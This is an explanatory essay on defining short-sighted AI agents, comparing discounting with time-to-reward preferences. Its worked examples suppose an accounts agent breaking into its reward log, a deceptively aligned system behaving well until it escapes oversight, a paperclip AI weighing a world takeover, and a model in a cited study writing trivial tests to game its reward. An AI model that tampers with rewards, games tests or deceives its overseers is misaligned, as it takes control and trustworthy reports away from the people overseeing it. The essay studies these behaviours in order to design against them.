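# Time-to-Reward and Discounting as Two Ways to Define a Short-Sighted AI Agent

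## Short-sighted agents and why anyone would want one

A short-sighted, or myopic, AI agent is a system that acts with some independence and chooses its actions only by their near-term results. In most engineering this is a defect, because an agent that ignores the future will do later work badly. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, want agents to be short-sighted. They reason that the most harmful things an AI agent could do take time to benefit it, so an agent with no interest in later benefits would not do them. Defining that lack of interest precisely requires a few ideas from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical scores.

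Suppose an agent keeps a company's accounts and works in steps of one hour. At each step it looks at the books, does something, and receives a reward of 1 if it matched invoices to payments correctly during that hour, or 0 if it did not. The reward is just a number that a training process or an environment gives out, and the agent may or may not care about it. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an online essay, therefore uses "reward" for what the training environment gives and "utility" for what the agent is internally trying to maximise.

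The standard assumption is that the agent tries to make the sum of its rewards, called the return, as large as possible. Some work falls into episodes, bounded stretches of activity over which the rewards are added up. If the accounts agent's episode is an eight-hour day, perfect work earns a return of 8. Other work has no natural end, and then the plain sum can grow without limit. An agent that earns 1 an hour for ever and an agent that earns 2 an hour for ever both arrive at infinity, which is no help in comparing them. The usual repair is a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay:

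return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted sum of exactly 10. Delay doesn't reduce a reward's value when γ = 1, and only r₀ counts when γ = 0.

An agent's horizon is the delay beyond which nothing affects its choices. A horizon differs from impatience, which is a preference for getting the same reward sooner. The agent with γ = 0.9 is impatient, but a reward fifty steps away still carries about half a per cent of its full weight, so a large enough reward at that distance could sway it. An agent that adds up only the current episode's rewards does have a horizon, at the episode's end.

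### The safety motive

Suppose the accounts agent notices that it could break into the log where the company records its rewards. Breaking in would take ten hours, during which it would match no invoices and earn nothing, but afterwards it could give itself a reward of 100 every hour. Over 1,000 hours, honest work earns 1,000 and the scheme earns 99,000, so an agent that adds up all its rewards has a very strong reason to break in. An agent with a horizon of eight hours counts only the rewards it would get in the next eight hours, which are 8 for honest work and 0 for breaking in. Whenever it considers starting, the larger rewards are still ten hours away, so it keeps matching invoices even if nobody has detected or forbidden the scheme.

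*Can time preferences make AI safe?*, a short online post, describes in general terms a deceptive AI that conceives its strategy by time t₁ and benefits from it only at a later time t₂. In between, the AI gives up some near-term utility in exchange for much more later. The post proposes giving an oracle, an AI built only to answer questions, a utility that drops to zero at a set time and stays there. If this cut-off falls between t₁ and t₂, the oracle cannot benefit from the strategy it has conceived, and it might even describe the strategy to its operators if doing so gained it some near-term utility.

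*Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates the trade-off with a button that gives an agent +1 reward in this episode and −10 in the next. The total is −9, so an agent that counts both episodes equally refrains from pressing it, but one that counts only the current episode presses. In this toy example the designer wants the agent to press, because refraining stands in for deception, which also gives up reward now for more reward later. Discounting could also make the agent press, but only if the discount factor per episode, γ, is below 0.1, since pressing is worth 1 − 10γ.

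The payoff from deception may also be very far away. Alignment researchers call a system deceptively aligned if it has goals its designers did not intend and behaves well during training so that it can pursue them afterwards. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, points out that this is worthwhile only if the system values what it can achieve after escaping oversight more than what it can achieve before. A language model that understood its situation early in training would expect much more training, with strong oversight continuing through much of the later part, so it would need a very long-term goal for the wait to be worthwhile. On this view, a horizon would not have to be very short to remove the motive, at least for a system early in its training.

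A very small experiment offers some support. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had a language model write tests for a programming task and then write code to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass, such as tests that all had the same right answer. It earned a high measured reward, but its code did poorly on better, held-back tests. The researchers then trained each step only on its own reward, which included an overseer's opinion of how useful the step would be later. This model earned a lower measured reward but did much better on the held-back tests. The task had only two steps, while the plot in the story lasts months, but the structure is the same, because an easy test is worth writing for the reward it brings one step later.

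Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose capacity for harm they considered limited. It may reduce performance, since an agent trained this way will also miss good strategies that its overseer cannot understand. The argument for accepting that loss is that people might no longer be able to judge the plans of future systems with strongly superhuman abilities.

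### Four things called myopia

The word "myopia" covers at least four properties in this literature. An agent may care little about later rewards, be unable to foresee them, plan only a few steps ahead, or have been trained only on short-term feedback. Only the first of these is a preference. Here, an agent cares about a reward if the prospect of it can change what the agent does, whether or not the agent feels anything.

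The cleanest example of the preference is Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, a theoretical design from Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. The computer stands in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types back a reply and a reward. When the operator leaves the room, the episode ends. The agent chooses its actions to maximise the current episode's reward and nothing else, and it cannot affect the outside world until the door opens, by which time the operator has already given out all of that reward. Power over the outside world is therefore useless to it. Cohen and colleagues argue that the agent would carry on with its task even if it became omniscient and saw clearly how to seize control of its reward. (The algorithm is far too demanding to run, since it has to simulate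 the whole world alongside many alternative worlds. Their claim is about a design.)

An agent may also pass up a later payoff because it cannot foresee it. If the accounts agent doesn't know what access to the reward log would bring, it will not spend ten hours getting it, and from outside it looks just as harmless as the agent with the eight-hour horizon. But better predictions would give it the motive, and AI developers work to improve their systems' predictions. *Can time preferences make AI safe?* lists as an advantage of the time preference that it doesn't limit the agent's intelligence.

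Short-term feedback is a property of how a system is trained. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines myopic training as training that makes no updates from outcomes beyond a limited time horizon. *MONA* uses an extreme case in which the training signal for each action contains only that action's reward, equivalent to setting γ = 0. Farquhar and colleagues hope this produces an agent that may know how to set up a hack but doesn't care about the reward from it. They warn that the method removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee this result. A system trained on single steps can still behave coherently over many, just as a language model trained to predict one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time can write a coherent paragraph.

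Training a system on short-term rewards does not ensure that it will have only short-term goals. *Non-myopia stories* describes an imaginary AI that collects stamps and receives a reward at the end of each day for that day's stamps. The daily reward is meant to make the AI episodically myopic, which the essay defines as caring only about what happens in the current training episode, here the day. But the reward fits both "as many stamps as possible by 11:59 tonight" and "as many stamps as possible, indefinitely", and the second goal is simpler to state because it needs no date. *Open Problems with Myopia* likewise separates myopic training from myopic cognition, because the training might produce the cognition but is not enough to ensure it. It adds that nobody has yet defined myopic cognition precisely.

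An agent that plans only a few steps ahead can still care about the distant future. A chess program may search only six moves deep in a game that will last sixty, yet it chooses moves that improve its chances of winning because it estimates how promising each position is at the edge of the search. Without this estimate, planning only a few steps ahead starts to produce the same behavior as a short-sighted preference. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes an agent that keeps acting indefinitely but plans inside a model of the world that stops after N steps. It will never put resources into a new capability that brings benefits only after more than N steps, and Holtman expects this to make its actions easier for people to interpret and oversee. Errors in its reward function about the far future would also do no immediate harm. Holtman lists as a further benefit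 that people could exploit the agent's short-sightedness if they ever had to fight it.

### One dated reward, two descriptions

So we have to define the preference separately from the agent's foresight, training and planning method. The simplest thing we can define it over is a dated reward, a pair (x, t) meaning a reward of size x that arrives after a delay t. For an agent that acts once an hour, (10, 3) is a reward of 10 that arrives in three hours.

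The usual description, discounting, multiplies a reward's size by γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is three steps away is worth 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 7.29 now. With γ = 0.5, it is worth 1.25. Discounting combines size and delay into one number, so a bigger reward can make up for a longer wait unless γ is 0.

The alternative is to measure directly how long the reward takes to arrive. For the reward (10, 3), the time-to-reward, written T, is three hours, and T would be infinite if the reward never came. T describes only the reward, not what the agent wants. "Time-to-reward" has no settled meaning in work on AI agents, and at least three preferences could go by that name. Under a deadline preference, rewards that arrive within some limit H count in full and later ones count for nothing, so (10, 3) is worth 10 if H is five hours and 0 if H is one. Under a minimum-time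 preference, the agent wants the expected time-to-reward to be as low as possible. Under a sooner-first preference, the agent always chooses the earlier reward and uses size only to break ties. The oracle in *Can time preferences make AI safe?* has a deadline preference, since its utility falls to zero at a set moment.

### Two traps in the wording

A "discount rate of zero" can describe an agent that cares only about the present or one that is perfectly patient. *Open Problems with Myopia* uses the phrase in the first sense. Its zero is the discount factor γ, which writers on reinforcement learning often call the discount rate. In economics, the discount rate ρ sets how quickly a payment loses value with delay, and the discount factor is γ = 1/(1 + ρ). At 5 per cent a year, a payment due next year counts for 1/1.05, or about 0.95, of the same payment today. At zero per cent, γ = 1, so a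 payment counts in full however long the delay.

"Time horizon" is confusing for a different reason, because it also names a measure of ability. Researchers who track AI capabilities use it for the length of task that a system can finish at a chosen success rate, usually measured in the hours a skilled person would need. An AI that does a person's day of work in twenty minutes has a one-day horizon on that measure, but it might care about nothing beyond the current minute. A much weaker system that fails at most ten-minute jobs could in principle have a goal that lies decades away.

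## What a discount factor does to distant rewards

An agent with discount factor γ values a dated reward (x, t) at xγ^t. The number γ is hard to picture, since 0.99 and 0.999 look almost the same, so it helps to convert it into a half-life, the delay after which a reward is worth half as much. Solving γ^h = ½ for h gives

half-life = ln 2 / ln(1/γ)

where ln is the natural logarithm. At γ = 0.9 the half-life is 6.6 steps. A reward of 10 is then worth 5 at a delay of 6.6 steps and 2.5 at 13.2 steps, and its value goes on halving without ever reaching zero. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGamma*, give 0.99 and 0.995 as the typical settings in standard algorithms. Their half-lives are 69 and 138 steps.

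### The effective horizon

Writers on reinforcement learning more often describe a discount factor by its "effective horizon", 1/(1 − γ). This sum of all the weights is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. In *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) offer it as a rule of thumb for how far ahead an agent optimises, beyond which rewards have little influence.

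It is no bound, though. At γ = 0.99, rewards that are 100 or more steps away carry 0.99^100 of the total weight, which is about 37%. For larger values of γ the share is much the same:

| γ | Half-life (steps) | Effective horizon (steps) | Weight at or beyond the effective horizon | Steps that hold 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 25% | 7 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 10 | 35% | 44 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 37% | 459 |
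| 0.999 | 693 | 1,000 | 37% | 4,603 |

An agent that discounts rewards can act differently from one with a hard cutoff. Suppose the designer of the accounts agent wants it to ignore everything more than eight hours away, and so gives it an effective horizon of eight hours, which means γ = 0.875 per hour. Honest work, which earns a reward of 1 an hour forever, is worth 8 to this agent. Breaking into the reward log, which earns 100 an hour after a ten-hour wait, is worth 100 × 0.875^10 × 8, or about 210. So the agent breaks in, which it would not do with a hard eight-hour cutoff.

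*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a theoretical work on learning agents, defines a more careful version of the measure. Its ε-effective horizon is the number of steps needed to hold all but a fraction ε of the total weight. For a constant γ, this is log ε / log γ, rounded up, and the last column of the table gives it for ε = 1%. Some weight always remains beyond this horizon, however small a designer makes ε. The same work treats a finite horizon as a separate case.

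### How long a larger payoff is worth waiting for

Whether the remaining weight matters depends on how big the distant reward is. Compare a reward of 1 now with a reward of M after a delay t. The agent waits if Mγ^t is greater than 1, and rearranging that gives

t < log₂(M) half-lives

Each time the payoff doubles, the agent will therefore wait up to one half-life longer for it. A payoff twice as large is worth waiting for if it comes within one half-life, one 1,000 times as large within about 10, and one a million times as large within about 20. The accounts agent could multiply its income by 100, which is worth a wait of 6.6 half-lives. The break-in takes ten hours, so the agent refrains only if its half-life is under about an hour and a half (γ below 0.63 per hour). If the log allowed 10,000 an hour, the half-life would have to be under 45 minutes. The designer therefore has to know how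 much the agent could gain before choosing γ.

One informal proposal for testing powerful AI systems safely relies on this calculation. In its example, an AI that wants paperclips could start a scheme to take over the world with a ten-minute phone call, but the scheme would take half a year to pay off. The Earth contains about 6 × 10²⁷ grams of matter. Adding a couple of orders of magnitude for the benefit of being left undisturbed, the proposal estimates the payoff from a takeover at roughly 10³⁰ times what the AI would otherwise get. That is close to 2¹⁰⁰, so the AI rejects the takeover if even the fastest possible one would take more than 100 half-lives, which is 100 seconds if the half-life is one second.

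Because the limit grows with the logarithm of the payoff, even a large error in the estimate changes it little. If the payoff were a million times larger than the estimate, the limit would rise only from 100 seconds to 120. For the same reason, making the payoff improbable doesn't lower the limit much. A one-in-a-million chance of the full payoff still has an expected value of 10²⁴, enough to justify waiting 80 half-lives. And there is no fixed limit for an AI that assigns even a tiny probability to some route to vastly more than 10³⁰ paperclips.

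A more serious reply is that power can compound. Suppose the AI can multiply its capacity to make paperclips by g for every step it spends gathering resources instead of making any. After n steps it can make gⁿ times as many, and it discounts them by γⁿ, so the plan is worth (gγ)ⁿ times as much as starting now. If gγ is greater than 1, waiting one more step is always better. This happens whenever the AI's power doubles in less than one half-life of the discount. A half-life of one second would require absurdly fast growth, but with a half-life of a year the AI would only have to double its resources annually, as fast-growing companies do. Taken literally, such an AI would gather resources forever and never make a paperclip, because it would always be better to start later. If the AI has to choose between gathering power and making paperclips, and gγ is less than 1, it is safer. If it can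 gather power while making paperclips at full speed, it doesn't have to delay any reward, so discounting gives it no reason to hold back.

### What changes if rewards have a ceiling

These replies need payoffs that can grow without limit. Suppose instead that no step can ever bring a reward above R, or below zero. Then everything from step n onwards is worth at most

Rγⁿ + Rγⁿ⁺¹ + Rγⁿ⁺² + … = Rγⁿ/(1 − γ)

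With γ = 0.9, R = 1 and n = 100, this is about 0.0003, so the agent would not give up a reward of 0.001 today to receive the maximum reward at every step forever, starting 100 steps from now.

The best defence of discounting as a safety measure is that a constant discount factor, combined with a ceiling on the reward per step, gives a usable horizon, which provides most of what one would want from a deadline. The designer chooses the smallest sacrifice worth worrying about, then finds the n at which all reward from step n onward is worth less than that sacrifice. If the sacrifice is one full reward of 1 in the present step, then nothing 22 or more steps away can justify it at γ = 0.9, and nothing 459 or more steps away can justify it at γ = 0.99.

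However, the ceiling has to apply to what the agent cares about, and the environment's usual rewards may not have one, since an agent that controls the log can write in any reward it likes. Suppose the designer caps the accounts agent's aims, so that any reward above 1 counts as 1. An agent that already earns 1 an hour then gains nothing by breaking in. An agent that earns only 0.5 an hour, perhaps because the invoices are a mess, could still double its reward. Doubling is worth waiting one half-life for, so the agent will spend ten hours breaking in if its half-life is longer than ten hours. An agent that earns 0.001 an hour could increase its reward by a factor of 1,000, so a half-life of just over an hour is enough. Even with the ceiling, then, how far ahead the agent will scheme depends on how much its honest work earns.

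The remaining 0.0003 can also matter when the alternatives are otherwise equal. If a long plan requires no sacrifice now, any positive payoff, however distant, makes it worth starting. So although the bound rules out sacrifices for the far future, distant rewards can still affect what the agent chooses.

### Discounting as a chance of survival

The discount factor γ can express a belief about risk as well as a preference. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which develops a theory of an ideal learning agent, notes that weighting by γ^t is appropriate if the agent has a probability γ of surviving each step. The weight on a future reward is then the chance that the agent survives to collect it. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, explain that if the agent faces a known, constant risk λ per unit of time, its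 chance of surviving to time t is e^(−λt), which corresponds to γ = e^(−λ).

If we read the discount factor as the chance of surviving each step, an agent with γ = 0.99 has a 1% chance of ending at each step. It lasts 100 steps on average, which is the effective horizon. But 37% of such agents last longer, so the effective horizon is an average rather than an upper limit.

An agent that discounts by preference and one that expects to end at a matching rate make the same choices as long as the risk of ending stays constant. If the second agent learns that this risk is lower than it thought, its γ rises and it becomes more patient, even though its preferences haven't changed. New evidence can therefore undo a design that relies on the agent believing its life will be short.

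If the risk is uncertain, distant rewards keep more of their weight, because an agent that has survived for a long time has reason to think the risk is low. Fedus and colleagues use one such case, hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt). With an average risk of 1% a step (k = 0.01), a reward 1,000 steps away keeps 9% of its value, compared with less than 0.01% under γ = 0.99. The hyperbolic weights add up to infinity, so capping the size of each reward no longer limits the total value of the distant future.

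### The case for and against one fixed γ

An agent that might run forever seems to need either discounting or an end date. In Hutter's example, an agent that works for n days can then take n² days of holiday, and only holidays bring reward. An agent that lives for 110 days does best by working for 10 and resting for 100. The ideal stretch of work grows with the agent's lifetime, so an immortal agent puts off the holiday forever and earns nothing. Any γ below 1 prevents this, because a holiday that starts after n days is worth at most γⁿ/(1 − γ), which approaches zero as n grows.

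Hutter is still uneasy about a fixed γ, because it introduces an arbitrary time scale of 1/(1 − γ) steps. One alternative he considers is to weight the reward at step k by k^(−α), for some constant α. The agent's effective horizon then grows in proportion to its age, much as a person of 40 might plan for the next 40 years and a child of five for the next five. This has some appeal for a general theory of intelligence, but it would be an odd choice for a short-sighted agent, because the agent would become more far-sighted the longer it ran.

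Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, takes a different approach and starts from seven axioms about which preferences a rational agent could have. Four are the standard conditions under which an agent's choices amount to maximising an expected value. The others require, roughly, that the agent judges plans by what they could actually lead to, that it ranks future plans the same way before and after acting, and that what it does far enough in the future makes almost no difference. A fixed γ with bounded rewards satisfies all seven, but Pitis gives an example showing that the axioms don't require γ to be fixed.

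Suppose an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths, and it can jump down a level but never climb back up. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the high path 50 and the middle path 0, and plans that switch between paths have values of their own. These values seem reasonable and satisfy the axioms. But if we set γ = 0.9 and choose rewards that fit the values of the low path and the switching plans, the high path is worth −30 and the middle path −20, so the middle path wrongly ranks above the high one. The same reversal occurs for every γ from 0 up to 1. The axioms imply a more general discount factor, which may depend on the situation and the action and may exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the distant future eventually counts for less.

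*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) derives a related result from preferences over whole histories. Its extra axiom holds that putting the same event in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their values by a factor between 0 and 1, which may depend on the event. A constant γ is the special case in which every event has the same factor. If some event has a factor of 0, nothing after it counts, so the agent has a real horizon. A constant discount factor can produce such a horizon only if it is 0 for every event.

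Pitis also offers a partial defence of the fixed γ, which implies that a small γ makes an agent short-sighted only if the rewards don't already include a forecast of the future. For any agent that satisfies the axioms, and any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, there is a reward function with which that γ produces the same best behavior. This function sets the reward for an action to its full long-run value, minus γ times the value expected from the next step onwards. At γ = 0 nothing is subtracted, so each action's reward is its long-run value, and an agent that looks at only one reward will behave like an ideal long-term planner. Farquhar and colleagues' training method deliberately makes limited use of this by including an overseer's opinion of how useful a step will be later.

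An agent that serves several aims may not have a single γ. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of a household robot working for two people, one more patient than the other. Under a similar set of axioms, no reward that depends only on the present situation and action can combine two such aims consistently, so the robot also has to keep track of what it has done before.

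### Other discount functions

Much of the appeal of a fixed γ is computational. Ko and Huh (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, trace this appeal to two properties. First, the weights multiply, so the discount from Monday to Friday equals the discount from Monday to Wednesday times the discount from Wednesday to Friday. Second, the discount depends only on the length of the delay, not its starting date. Under mild conditions, exponential discounting is the only kind with both properties. If the starting date matters, an agent can still work out its best plan one step at a time, but the plan has to vary with the date. If the weights don't multiply, the step-by-step method fails, and the agent may no longer want to follow its earlier plan. Ko and Huh get around this by using simulated runs to calculate directly how a small change in the present situation would affect the total discounted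 reward.

*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) lets the agent's policy depend on the time as well as the situation, which allows any discount function that never rises, at least over a known number of steps. The paper also shows that γ alone doesn't determine how long an agent will wait. On a small grid with six possible destinations, an agent with γ = 0.8 that cares only about the average payoff heads for a gamble four moves away. With the same γ, an agent with a moderate dislike of risk goes six moves, and one with a stronger dislike goes eight moves for a guaranteed payoff.

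Discount functions can also fall faster than γ^t, and *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its theoretical results to such functions. For example, if the weight at a delay of t steps were ½ raised to the power t², a payoff 10³⁰ times larger would be worth waiting for up to 9 steps, compared with 99 steps under ordinary discounting with a half-life of one step. An even larger payoff could still justify a longer wait.

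Developers often set γ to help a system learn, so its value may be a poor guide to what they want. Wang and colleagues point out that when developers want a high long-run total, a γ below 1 is better understood as a way to limit errors in the system's estimates. They train a network to choose γ for each situation, from 0.900 to 0.999, which gives half-lives from under 7 steps to almost 700. In a four-week live test on the JD Logistics platform, their system did better than a standard version of the same algorithm. They were not trying to make the system prefer near or distant rewards, so the value of γ in a training program is weak evidence of either preference.

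### Steps and seconds

These half-lives are measured in steps, which can be any length. At γ = 0.99, the half-life of 69 steps is 69 seconds for an agent that acts once a second, but 0.69 seconds for one that acts a hundred times a second. Tallec and colleagues note that if γ stays the same while the steps get shorter, the agent becomes increasingly short-sighted in real time. Designers can prevent this by choosing γ for a unit of time, such as a second, and raising it to the power of the step length in that unit. A γ of 0.99 per second becomes 0.99^0.01, or about 0.9999, per hundredth of a second. Small errors in γ matter, as Pitis points out that raising it from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant stream of rewards by over 10%.

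Steps of uneven length cause a different problem. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that the standard formula gives the first reward its full weight, however long the step before it lasts, whereas a sum over real time would discount it. If all steps are equally long, this scales every option by the same amount and changes no choices. But if an agent can choose between a one-second action with a reward of 9 and a one-hour action with a reward of 10, the standard formula discounts neither reward, so the agent takes the 10. With a discount factor of 0.99 per second, the 10 would be worth practically nothing, and the agent would take the 9.

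An agent that works through software will often face choices like this, because one command may finish in a millisecond and another may start a job that takes a month. If the discount applies per step, both commands reduce the value of later rewards by the same factor. Even an agent with a half-life of one step could then discount the reward from a slow scheme with a few long steps less than the reward from an honest task with many short ones.

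## What it means to care about the time to a reward

Instead of working with half-lives and step lengths, a designer can state the agent's preference directly in terms of T, the time-to-reward. Under a deadline preference, a dated reward (x, t) is worth x if t ≤ H and 0 otherwise, and an agent with several rewards adds up the ones that arrive within H. If the agent has a single goal worth 1 and doesn't know when it will reach that goal, the expected value of a plan is the probability that T ≤ H, so the agent picks the plan most likely to reach the goal by H.

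The minimum-time preference depends only on the expected time-to-reward, E[T], not on the reward's size. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) specifies robot tasks this way. The robot receives −1 at every time step until the episode ends when it reaches its target, so it gets the highest total by reaching the target as fast as possible.

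An agent with the sooner-first preference chooses the reward that arrives sooner and uses size only to break ties. This rule covers only rewards whose arrival times are known. One natural way to extend it to uncertain times is to compare the chance of a reward at the earliest possible step, and to look at the next step only if those chances are equal.

Discounting adds up a whole stream of rewards, so nobody has to decide which of them is "the" reward. A deadline can also apply to a stream, but a minimum-time agent needs an event that stops the clock. For the accounts agent, the event could be the next correct match or the closing of the year's books. If it is the next match, and that match is an hour away, a ten-hour break-in can only delay it. If it is the closing of the books, the agent gains from anything that speeds up the year's work, including projects that take weeks. In both cases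 nothing counts after the event, whatever date it falls on.

The designer also has to define the rewarding event carefully. In one of Vasan and colleagues' tasks, a simulated arm has to touch a target with its fingertip, and the episode ends only if the fingertip is barely moving when it arrives. If contact alone ended the episode, the fastest solution might be to swing straight through the target. A sooner-first agent also needs a minimum size for what counts as a reward. Otherwise it will take a reward of 0.001 now over a reward of 1,000 one step later.

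### What discounting already says about arrival times

Suppose an agent has one goal, which gives a reward of 1 on arrival and nothing before or after. Its discounted return is γ^T, where T is the time it takes to reach the goal, or 0 if it never does. The agent therefore maximises E[γ^T], so discounting already gives it a preference about time-to-reward. *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis* (2024) uses this in a deterministic setting, where a state with a higher value is fewer steps from the goal.

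The other common way to specify such a task is to charge for time. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests its theory on both kinds of task, one with a reward only at the goal and one with the same reward at every step, which makes the agent finish quickly if that reward is negative. If each step before arrival costs 1 and there is no discounting, the total is −T, and the agent minimises E[T]. With discounting, the total is

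−(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1)) = −(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

For a given γ, the total differs between plans only through γ^T, and a higher γ^T gives a better total. This still holds after averaging over uncertain dates, so a discounted step cost ranks plans exactly as E[γ^T] does. A designer who adds a cost per step but leaves γ at 0.99 has therefore specified ordinary discounting rather than a minimum-time preference.

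With a penalty of 1 per step, the discounted total over T steps is (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), which approaches T as γ approaches 1. Minimising expected time is therefore the undiscounted limit of a step penalty. The sooner-first preference appears at the other end of the scale, when γ is close to 0. For example, if all rewards are whole numbers from 1 to 100 and γ is below 0.01, even a reward of 100 is worth less than 1 after one step of delay, so the agent always takes the earlier reward and uses size only to break ties. "Get the reward as soon as possible" therefore doesn't describe a short-sighted agent if it means minimising expected time, because that preference lies at the patient end of the scale, where γ is near 1.

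If γ is the agent's chance of surviving each step, E[γ^T] is the probability that it survives long enough to reach its goal. An agent that discounts and has one goal therefore acts as if it had a deadline on an unknown date, whereas an agent with a deadline preference has a fixed deadline. Koenig and Simmons (1994), in *How to Make Reactive Planners Risk-Sensitive*, found a related link that lets a planner built to maximise the chance of reaching a goal also handle risk-seeking attitudes.

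*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) treats deadlines and discounting as two ways to weight rewards by when they arrive. Its "constant horizon" gives weight 1 to every reward fewer than H steps away and 0 to the rest. In this broad sense a deadline is a discount function, though no single discount factor γ above 0 can reproduce it.

### Trading size against delay

If the reward has a fixed size and the dates are certain, an agent picks the earliest date under discounting (at any γ strictly between 0 and 1), minimum-time or sooner-first. When the size varies or the date is uncertain, the agent's choice can depend on which rule it follows.

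Economists have studied the first case closely. *Time Preference* (Fishburn and Rubinstein, 1982) sets out conditions on choices between dated rewards, which *Choice Over Time* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2007) restates. The agent can rank any two dated rewards, and its rankings never form a cycle. It prefers a larger reward on the same date, and it prefers a positive reward sooner. Its preferences have no sudden jumps. If two dated rewards are equally good, they stay equally good when both move by the same amount of time, a condition called stationarity. An agent that meets all of these conditions chooses as if it valued (x, t) at γ^t u(x), where u(x) is how much it cares about a reward of size x.

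The theorem holds for *any* γ between 0 and 1, provided u changes to match. Suppose an agent values (x, t) at 0.9^t × x. Squaring every value doesn't change their order, so the same agent also chooses as if it valued (x, t) at 0.81^t × x². The half-life is 6.6 steps in the first description and 3.3 in the second, but both imply the same choice between any two certain dated rewards. Benoît and Ok (2007), in *Delay aversion*, conclude that discount factors can't be used to compare attitudes to delay in such choices. They add that preferences over streams of rewards do determine γ, but that comparing two agents by γ alone can still mislead, because u also affects how willing an agent is to wait.

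Manzini and Mariotti note that, for positive rewards, one can also take logarithms and write the value equivalently as u(x) − t, with u suitably rescaled. Here u(x) is the number of steps the reward is worth waiting for, and the agent subtracts the actual wait, t. For the agent with γ = 0.9, doubling the reward makes up for 6.6 extra steps. For single rewards on known dates, discounting is therefore a preference about time-to-reward, with an exchange rate between size and time.

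Under the sooner-first preference, no reward is large enough to make up for any delay, so an agent that acts once a second takes a reward of 1 now over a reward of a million one second later. The preference also breaks the condition against jumps, since it ranks 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 now above 1 a step later, but not 0 now. The accounts agent with this preference would never give up an hour's reward to break into the log, however large the later reward. But if it has run out of invoices, and the break-in leads to the earliest reward still available, it will start breaking in at once, even if that reward is a thousand steps away.

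An agent with a deadline preference is almost the reverse of this, because it doesn't mind waiting within the deadline. If it is offered a reward of 1 now or 2 at step 100, an agent with a 100-step deadline waits for the 2. An agent with γ = 0.99 takes the 1, because 2 × 0.99^100 is about 0.73. The deadline agent is also indifferent between a reward of 1 now and the same reward at step 100, so it has no reason to hurry. To make it hurry, a designer would have to add something, such as a rule that earlier rewards win ties or a mild discount inside the deadline.

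This patience can be dangerous if a harmful plan is quick enough. An eight-hour horizon kept the accounts agent honest because breaking in took ten hours. If breaking in took only three, the agent would do it, because five hours of rewards at 100 each would total 500, compared with 8 for a day of honest work. With a deadline, though, the designer needs to know only how long a scheme takes to produce any reward, not how much reward it would produce, as with γ.

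### When the arrival date is uncertain

In a timing lottery, the size of the reward is fixed but its arrival time is random. Suppose one reward of 1 arrives at step 10 for certain, and another is equally likely to arrive at step 1 or step 19. The average wait is ten steps for both.

| Preference | What the agent compares | Certain date | Gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting, γ = 0.9 | E[γ^T] | 0.35 | 0.52 | Gamble |
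| Minimum-time | Expected wait | 10 steps | 10 steps | Indifferent |
| Deadline, H = 10 | Chance of arriving in time | 100% | 50% | Certain date |
| Sooner-first | Chance of arriving at step 1 | 0% | 50% | Gamble |

The discounter gambles because the value it assigns to a reward falls steeply at first as the delay grows, then levels off. Moving the reward from step 10 to step 1 adds 0.55 to its value, while moving it from step 10 to step 19 subtracts only 0.21.

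In *Time Lotteries*, DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2018) show that this happens for every γ between 0 and 1, however the agent values rewards of different sizes. It also happens under hyperbolic discounting and any other convex discount function, meaning one that falls by less with each further step of delay. In the supplement to the published version (2020), they prove that no discount function that keeps falling but stays above zero forever can produce the opposite preference at every delay. To do so, it would have to fall by at least as much at each step as at the step before, so it would eventually go below zero.

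Most people do not choose like discounters. DeJarnette and colleagues asked 197 people, with real payments at stake, questions such as whether they would rather have $15 in two weeks or take a 75% chance of getting it in one week and a 25% chance of getting it in five. When delays ran up to 12 weeks, 66% chose the certain date on the first question, and only 3% chose the riskier dates on all five questions. When delays ran up to five weeks, the figures were 56% and 10%. Longer delays should make the gamble more attractive to a discounter, but participants chose it less often when the delays were longer. These results don't show what an AI agent would choose, but a designer who picks discounting also picks an attitude to risk that most people don't share.

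A discounting agent can take large risks to get a reward sooner. At γ = 0.9, a reward that is certain to arrive at step 10 is worth about 35% as much as an immediate one. The agent would therefore prefer a 36% chance of getting the reward immediately, with a 64% chance of never getting it. A minimum-time agent would refuse that gamble, and so would an agent with a 10-step deadline.

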